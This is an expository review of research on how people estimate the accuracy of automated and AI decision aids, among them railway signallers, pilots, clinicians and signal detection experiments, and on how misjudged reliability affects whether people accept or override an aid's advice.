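One question in Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* comes closer to reliability, asking how much of the time people think they can trust AI to provide correct information. But "AI" could mean a chatbot, a search summary or a navigation app, so there is still no single accuracy figure to compare the answers with. A survey could do better by asking people how many of their last ten health questions a particular chatbot answered wrongly, and having doctors check those ten answers. For now, the closest match between belief and measured accuracy for a chatbot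 is the 80% and 82% from the experiment with school mathematics problems.

### Signallers and pilots

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied railway signallers with long experience of a real system, Automated Route Setting. Parts of the UK railway have used it for decades to set train routes according to the timetable and decide which late trains go first. Signallers watch it and step in when they think it will make a poor choice. The researchers observed 21 signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes at a time, recording each one's activity every five seconds, and gave them a 19-statement questionnaire.

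Signallers with similar workloads spent anywhere from 1% to 19% of their time intervening. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for overall trust, for the system's feedback and for one statement about reliability. Ratings on the statements about competence did not distinguish the two groups. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding was the strongest dimension, and that trust in real safety-critical systems may differ fundamentally from trust in laboratory aids.

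"Strongest" means that understanding best distinguished signallers who intervened little from those who intervened a lot, not that signallers rated it highest or thought reliability unimportant. Every signaller agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, and a belief they all share cannot explain why they behave differently. Researchers make reliability matter in the laboratory by comparing aids that are right 60% and 90% of the time, but a railway would not keep a system that was right only 60% of the time.

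The comparison of low and high interveners also involved only 13 people. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, there were 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. Balfe and colleagues found nine, so some of the differences are probably real, but the ranking of one dimension above another is uncertain. One signaller whom they observed twice at the same workstation, on days when trains were running smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

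The signallers agreed that the system did well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did well during disruption. They were keeping separate estimates for different conditions, which is the recommended approach under the benchmark when the mix of cases changes. A single rating that averaged the two could make a signaller with firm views about both seem undecided.

In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline about their cockpit automation. Many said they watched it more closely where they thought it was less reliable, particularly when it switched modes. One wrote of the function that levels an aircraft off at a chosen height, "I assume it is going to fail." That pilot almost certainly did not believe it failed most of the time. Assuming failure is a way to stay alert, and a researcher who took the statement as an estimate of reliability would badly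 misread it.

### Clinicians and simulated second opinions

Simulations with real professionals let researchers set the aid's accuracy. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined six studies from 2021 to 2025 involving more than 300 medical professionals. Each clinician made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians | AI's accuracy | Followed the AI when it disagreed |
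|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 12 | 80% | 13% |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 44% |
| Heart recordings | 21 | – | 32% |
| Endoscopy (three studies) | 274 in all | 80% | 26–30% |

The AI's accuracy hardly varied across the tasks for which the paper reports it, but clinicians followed the AI more than three times as often on spinal X-rays as on knee scans. They followed it most in a task where it was less accurate than the average clinician. A difference in the AI's reliability therefore cannot explain the difference in reliance. The X-ray study had only seven participants and 12 images, so the exact figure may not mean much.

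Nobody asked the clinicians how accurate they thought the AI was. The clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 72% of disagreements with the AI, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. That may be right, but a clinician can keep their own answer without underestimating the AI. If a clinician and an AI are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, so a clinician who cannot tell when the AI is right loses no accuracy by ignoring it.

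The headline result, that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately only 28% of the time, is also poor evidence that they misjudged its accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the clinician accepts correct advice after a wrong first answer or rejects wrong advice after a right one. When both are right from the start, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence rises. In the same example, the clinician and the AI are both right in 64% of cases, disagree in 32% and are both wrong in 4%. A clinician who settled every disagreement correctly and became less sure of every shared mistake, but was already fully confident whenever both were right, would score 36%.

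### Judging beliefs when the true figure is unknown

A field study that doesn't measure a system's true accuracy cannot show whether workers overestimate or underestimate it, but it can show that some of them must be wrong. If two signallers at the same workstation estimate the system's accuracy over the past month at 80% and 96%, their estimates are off by at least eight points on average, whatever the true accuracy is. Researchers cannot make this calculation from a questionnaire that asks workers to rate their agreement from one to five.

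Comparing sites is riskier because errors can cancel out in the average. Alarms from the airport scanner would be right 16% of the time at an airport where 1% of bags hold a threat and 68% of the time at one where 10% do. If officers at both airports estimated 42%, their average would match the average of the two true figures, even though every officer was wrong by 26 points. Researchers should therefore compare each worker's estimate only with the record of the system that worker uses, broken down by conditions such as normal operation and disruption.

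A fairly small review can provide that record. If a system is right 95% of the time, expert review of 200 randomly chosen decisions would usually estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points of the true figure. Asking staff how accurate the system was over the same period, for the same kind of decision, would then test their beliefs directly. A patient's later history may show whether a diagnosis was correct. For train routes, reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as an error, because holding one train back may spare several others a delay.

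## What a wrong estimate does to the decision to accept or override

A signaller or doctor who misjudges an aid's accuracy may still use it well. When the aid's answer matches their own, they will usually give that answer however accurate they think the aid is. Their estimate matters when the two answers differ, and its effect then depends on how sure they are of their own.

### Comparing the aid with one's own confidence

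In the simplest disagreement, the person chooses one of two possible answers and the aid gives the other, so exactly one of them is right. The two answers were equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The person's errors are independent of the aid's, and the person's confidence is a fair estimate of their chance of being right.

The aid is more likely to be right than the person if its accuracy is higher than the person's confidence, so comparing the two percentages is enough to decide whether to follow it. The chance that the aid is the one that is right can be calculated with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The log-odds are 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.94 for 95%. The calculation subtracts the log-odds of the person's confidence from the log-odds of the aid's accuracy, then converts the result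 back to a probability. A positive result means the aid is more likely to be right.

Here are two users who apply this rule correctly but have the wrong figure for the aid (log-odds in brackets):

| | Underrated aid | Overrated aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | 95% (2.94) | 70% (0.85) |
| User's estimate of it | 80% (1.39) | 90% (2.20) |
| User's confidence in the opposite answer | 85% (1.73) | 80% (1.39) |
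| Decision | Override | Accept |
| Chance the decision is right, as the user sees it | 59% | 69% |
| Actual chance the decision is right | 23% | 37% |

A wrong estimate of the aid's reliability can lead users to the wrong decision even when they reason well from it. A user who underrates the aid overrides it, although it is right with probability 0.77, and a user who overrates the aid accepts its answer, although their own is right with probability 0.63.

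Over 100 cases on which the user is 85% sure, the 95% aid would get 95 right and the user 85, so overriding it loses ten correct answers. Accepting the 70% aid also loses ten per 100 cases, since the user would have got 80 right. The user disagrees with the underrated 95% aid in about 18 of 100 cases and with the overrated 70% aid in about 38. Because the same loss is spread over fewer disagreements with the better aid, each decision to override it is much more likely to be wrong than each decision to accept the worse one.

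A wrong estimate changes the decision only when the user's confidence in their own answer lies between the estimate and the aid's true accuracy. A user who thinks a 95% accurate aid is only 80% accurate would still follow it when 60% sure of their own answer, and would be right to override it when 97% sure. The estimate can matter even less when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If missing a bomb is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary search, an officer should open a bag whenever the chance of a bomb is above about 0.1%. The officer should therefore open the bag after an alarm whether they think 5% or 50% of alarms are genuine.

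### Underrating wastes an aid, and overrating can do harm

Confidence varies from case to case, so the overall cost of a wrong estimate is smaller than these disagreements suggest. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, treats each case as giving the person some evidence, which is stronger on some cases than on others. For someone who gets 84% right alone and always follows the more probable answer, it predicts these results:

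| Aid's accuracy | User's estimate | Accuracy alone | With the aid and the wrong estimate | With the aid and the right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| 70% | 90% | 84% | 83% | 86% |

The user who underrates the good aid still gains ten points from it, but the one who overrates the poor aid does slightly worse than with no aid, because they give up too many correct answers to follow it. With the right estimate, even the 70% aid would have helped, since the user would have followed it only when very unsure.

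Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, according to which aids may start to do harm when their reliability falls to around 70–75%. With two equally likely answers and independent errors, any aid that is right more than half the time can help someone who gives it the correct weight and spends no time or attention consulting it. A threshold of 70% must therefore come from how people use aids, or from the time and attention that aids require. Zhang and colleagues also note that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks, in which case they may know that the aid is poor.

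### The same mistake at 60% and at 99%

When a user underestimates an aid's accuracy by five percentage points, the effect on how they judge a disagreement depends heavily on the aid's true accuracy. Suppose an aid is 60% accurate, the user thinks it is 55% accurate, and the user is 58% sure of the opposite answer. The aid has a 52% chance of being right, but the user puts that chance at 47%. The user therefore wrongly overrides the aid, though the two answers were almost equally likely to be right.

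Now suppose the aid is 99% accurate, the user thinks it is 94% accurate, and the user is 97% sure of their own answer. When the two disagree, the aid has a 75% chance of being right, but the user puts it at 33%. The aid makes one error in 100 cases and the user expects six, so the user has overestimated its error rate sixfold. Underestimating accuracy by five points changes the log-odds by 1.84 here, compared with only 0.20 when accuracy is near 50%.

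In both examples, a user who overrides the aid gets two more answers wrong per 100 cases on which they are that sure. Whether the mistake is worse near 100% depends on the consequences of an error. Two more errors on top of 40 will hardly matter to anyone, but when the aid would have made only one, they triple the number of patients with a wrong diagnosis. Somebody presumably bought a 99% aid for that setting because errors there are serious.

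### An average applied to a single case

A user can also estimate the aid's overall accuracy correctly and still make the wrong decision, because that accuracy may not apply to the case in front of them. Suppose an aid is right on 97.5% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and one case in five is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A user who is 75% sure of the opposite answer on an unusual case will conclude from the 90% figure that the aid has a 75% chance of being right, when the chance is actually 33%.

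Some aids report how strong their evidence is in each case. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments in which 113 adults at Flinders University judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The simulated aid was 93% accurate. In two of the experiments, it gave a strength rating with each answer, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants learned that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right.

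The ratings corresponded to a much wider range of accuracy than participants could have guessed. Given how the researchers generated them, a verdict rated 2.14 was right about 99.8% of the time, and one rated 0.20 about 65% of the time. Someone who was 85% sure of the other colour should have accepted the first verdict and overridden the second. Yet people who saw the ratings did no better than people who saw only a colour, perhaps because using the ratings took too much effort. The researchers also hadn't told them how the ratings translated into probabilities.

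A similar result comes from a simulation in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that displaying the adviser's confidence did not help people use it more accurately, save time or change their trust. Some earlier experiments did find a benefit from alarms that indicated several levels of likelihood. Participants in those experiments also had to do a second task by hand, so they may have had less time to check the advice and more need for a signal of when to check it.

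### How much bad use comes from bad estimates

In the examples so far, people used aids badly because they misjudged them or applied a correct average to the wrong case. There are other causes, and Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sort the errors into three kinds. In a recognition error, people don't realise that they can choose between using the automation and doing the task themselves. In an appraisal error, they misjudge how well one of the options would turn out. In an action error, they knowingly pick the option with the worse expected result.

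Misjudging either an aid's reliability or one's own ability is an appraisal error. A person's choice alone does not show which kind of error they made. In an experiment reported by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce in 2000, 83% of participants chose their own decisions over those of a superior aid. They could have underrated the aid, overrated themselves, or known the aid was better and still preferred to be paid for their own work. The students who turned down an aid straight after reading how many errors it had made are more likely to have made action errors, since they had the relevant figures in front of them.

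Other results also suggest that people's estimates of an aid's reliability are only loosely related to how much they use it. In the warehouse experiments, people the researchers had misled about the automation held different beliefs about it but used it about equally often. In a combat identification task, belief in the aid did not correlate with reliance on it.

The ship-classification experiments had more mixed results. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the aid's recommendation when they thought it was more reliable than their own answer, which follows the rule. But a period of low reliability made their estimates and acceptance diverge, and acceptance sometimes followed the aid's true reliability more closely than the estimates did.

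The students may have accepted more recommendations when the aid improved because, as in the experiment with synthetic faces, a better aid agrees with people more often even if they ignore it. This explanation doesn't require the students to have known more about the aid than they could say. Suppose a student classifies 80% of ships correctly alone and accepts only recommendations that match their own choice. If mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong types, this student will accept 72% of recommendations from an aid that is right 90% of the time, and 27% from an aid that is right 30% of the time. The student's acceptance rate would therefore rise as soon as the aid recovered, even if their opinion of the aid stayed the same.

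### Falling short with a 93% aid

Bartlett and McCarley's participants had enough information to estimate the aid's reliability accurately. The instructions gave the true figure of 93%, and the aid was right at about that rate over 50 practice trials and then 100 more. After every trial, a message said whether the participant's answer was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right.

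Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid, so they would have done better by copying it. The table compares their result with what a person who is right 84% of the time alone could expect from various strategies:

| Use of the aid | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 84% |
| Toss a coin at every disagreement | 89% |
| *Participants' actual result* | *about 90%* |
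| Follow it in a random 93% of disagreements | 92% |
| Always follow it | 93% |
| Override it only when more than 93% sure | 95% |
| Combine one's own evidence with the strength ratings in the best possible way | 96% |

Scoring points for correct answers, which the researchers tried in the third experiment, made no clear difference.

The researchers also estimated how strong people's own evidence had to be before they contradicted the aid. In signal detection theory, a person answers "orange" when the evidence for orange passes a cutoff, and the aid's verdict should move that cutoff. Participants moved it in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They overrode the aid whenever they were more than about 76–79% sure, but they should have waited until they were 93% sure.

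Someone who used the aid perfectly but believed it was 76–79% accurate would behave exactly this way. But participants would have had to underrate it badly. In the face-matching experiment, the average estimate for the 95% accurate system was 88%. With that belief, people in the dot task should still have moved their cutoff about three-quarters of the way. An underestimate of that size could explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

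Overconfidence in one's own judgement would produce the same behaviour even in people who judged the aid's reliability correctly. People who felt 93% sure when their evidence justified only about 78% would override the aid at the same point as someone who underrated it. A third possibility is a general reluctance to adjust cutoffs. Bartlett and McCarley note that people also move their cutoffs too little when researchers change how common a signal is or the penalty for each kind of error, a "sluggish" adjustment that has nothing to do with opinions of machines.

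It isn't certain that people were moving a cutoff. A model in which each person sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of how sure they feel, fitted the data equally well, but only by assuming that these shares were scattered evenly from 0% to 100% across participants. Bartlett and McCarley find that implausible and prefer the explanation in which everyone adjusts their cutoff too little. The two models would predict different behavior if some images were much easier than others. People who move a cutoff would override the aid mostly on easy images, where they feel sure, while people who defer at random would override it equally often on easy and hard ones.

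### Better aids and larger losses

In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had 127 participants do a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible level, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people do not increase their reliance on an aid as it improves or as their own task gets harder.

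The supplement to the paper, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives the formula for the ideal cutoff. After an alert, the user should move the cutoff by the log-odds of the alert's predictive value, divided by their sensitivity (how well they can tell the two kinds of case apart unaided). This is why users must adjust most when the aid is reliable and the task is hard. For someone who gets 84% right alone, the ideal shift is 0.55 units with a 75% aid and 1.47 units with a 95% aid. For someone who gets 69% right alone, the shifts are twice as large.

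A fixed opinion of all aids would be enough to produce the pattern. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a person would lose by treating every aid as 75% accurate and otherwise using it perfectly:

| Person's accuracy alone | 75% aid | 85% aid | 95% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (easier task) | 0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 69% (harder task) | 0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The students in the ship experiments initially expected about 70%, so an opinion of this kind is plausible. But someone who knew each aid's accuracy and always moved the cutoff half as far as they should would also lose most with the best aid. *Leaving money on the table* finds substantial losses when it compares people's performance with an optimal strategy, but this comparison cannot show whether a better estimate would have prevented them.

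### Separating a wrong belief from poor use of a correct one

Hiding the case itself, so that the person sees only the aid's verdict, is the cleanest way to separate poor use of an estimate from errors in the estimate. Anyone who thinks the aid is right more than half the time should then follow it every time, so errors of a few points in the estimate no longer matter. People often don't do this. Bartlett and McCarley cite experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995 and by Wiegmann in 2002 in which people without access to the raw data tended to follow an aid about as often as it was right. This habit, called probability matching, lowers accuracy even if the person's estimate is perfect. Following a 75% aid on a random 75% of cases gives an accuracy of 62.5%, while following it every time would give 75%.

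If people misuse an aid because they misjudge its accuracy, telling them its true accuracy should help. In the lie-detection experiment, people expected any adviser to be right about three times in five, and the low-quality adviser made their final answers worse than their own first guesses. When Bhattacharya and colleagues disclosed the advisers' accuracy, people relied less on the low-quality and medium-quality advisers, and their final answers were no longer worse than their first guesses. Reliance on the high-quality adviser did not change, presumably because people already believed the accuracy they were shown. Wrong estimates seem to explain most of the misuse in this experiment.

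If telling people an aid's reliability doesn't change their decisions to accept or override it, they may have disbelieved the figure, or they may have believed it without acting on it. Researchers can distinguish these by asking for another estimate after the disclosure and looking separately at the people whose estimate is now right. If those people still override a 95% reliable aid when they are 80% sure of their own answer, a wrong estimate is not the cause.

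In every case, researchers can also record the person's confidence before they see the advice and their estimate of the chance that the advice is right. The ship experiments came close to this by collecting a confidence rating for each ship and an estimate of the aid's accuracy on the next one. Together, the two numbers imply a decision, which researchers can compare with what the person did and with the best available choice. Suppose ideal use would get 95% of cases right, the decisions implied by people's stated beliefs would get 92%, and people actually get 90%. Wrong beliefs then account for a loss of three percentage points, and failure to act on those beliefs accounts for another two. Researchers need to check people's beliefs about themselves as well as about the aid, because errors in either can contribute to the three-point loss. Replacing only people's estimates of the aid with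 the true figure would show how much of that loss came from misjudging the aid.

This method can make people who report their beliefs roughly seem to act against them. Someone who feels 83% sure but reports 80% will look inconsistent if they override an aid they think is 82% accurate, even though they followed their actual beliefs. Asking for both numbers may also prompt people to compare them when they otherwise would not, so some participants should do the task without the questions.

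A simpler alternative is to ask people in advance how sure they would have to be to overrule the aid. Someone who estimates the aid's accuracy at 90% but would overrule it when 70% sure is making poor use of their own estimate, at least when both kinds of error are equally bad. Researchers can detect this mismatch without knowing the aid's true accuracy.

All of these comparisons need a fair definition of ideal use, which is hard to set when people have other work to do. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, studied people who tracked a moving target while an imperfect aid detected threats. Participants learned the outcome after each trial, and their behaviour moved towards a theoretical optimum that took account of their ability to check the aid's output. They gave up some accuracy at spotting threats to focus more on tracking, which raised their overall performance, although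 a researcher who scored only threat detection would have counted this as misuse.

Schuler also found, in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, that people were more likely to follow an alarm without checking when a larger share of alarms were genuine, and more likely to trust a silence when a larger share of silences were correct. They checked more when the automation was worse. Checking is a third option besides accepting and overriding, and it can make a rough estimate good enough. If a two-second check shows whether the aid is right, a user who cannot say whether it is 80% or 90% accurate loses very little by checking.
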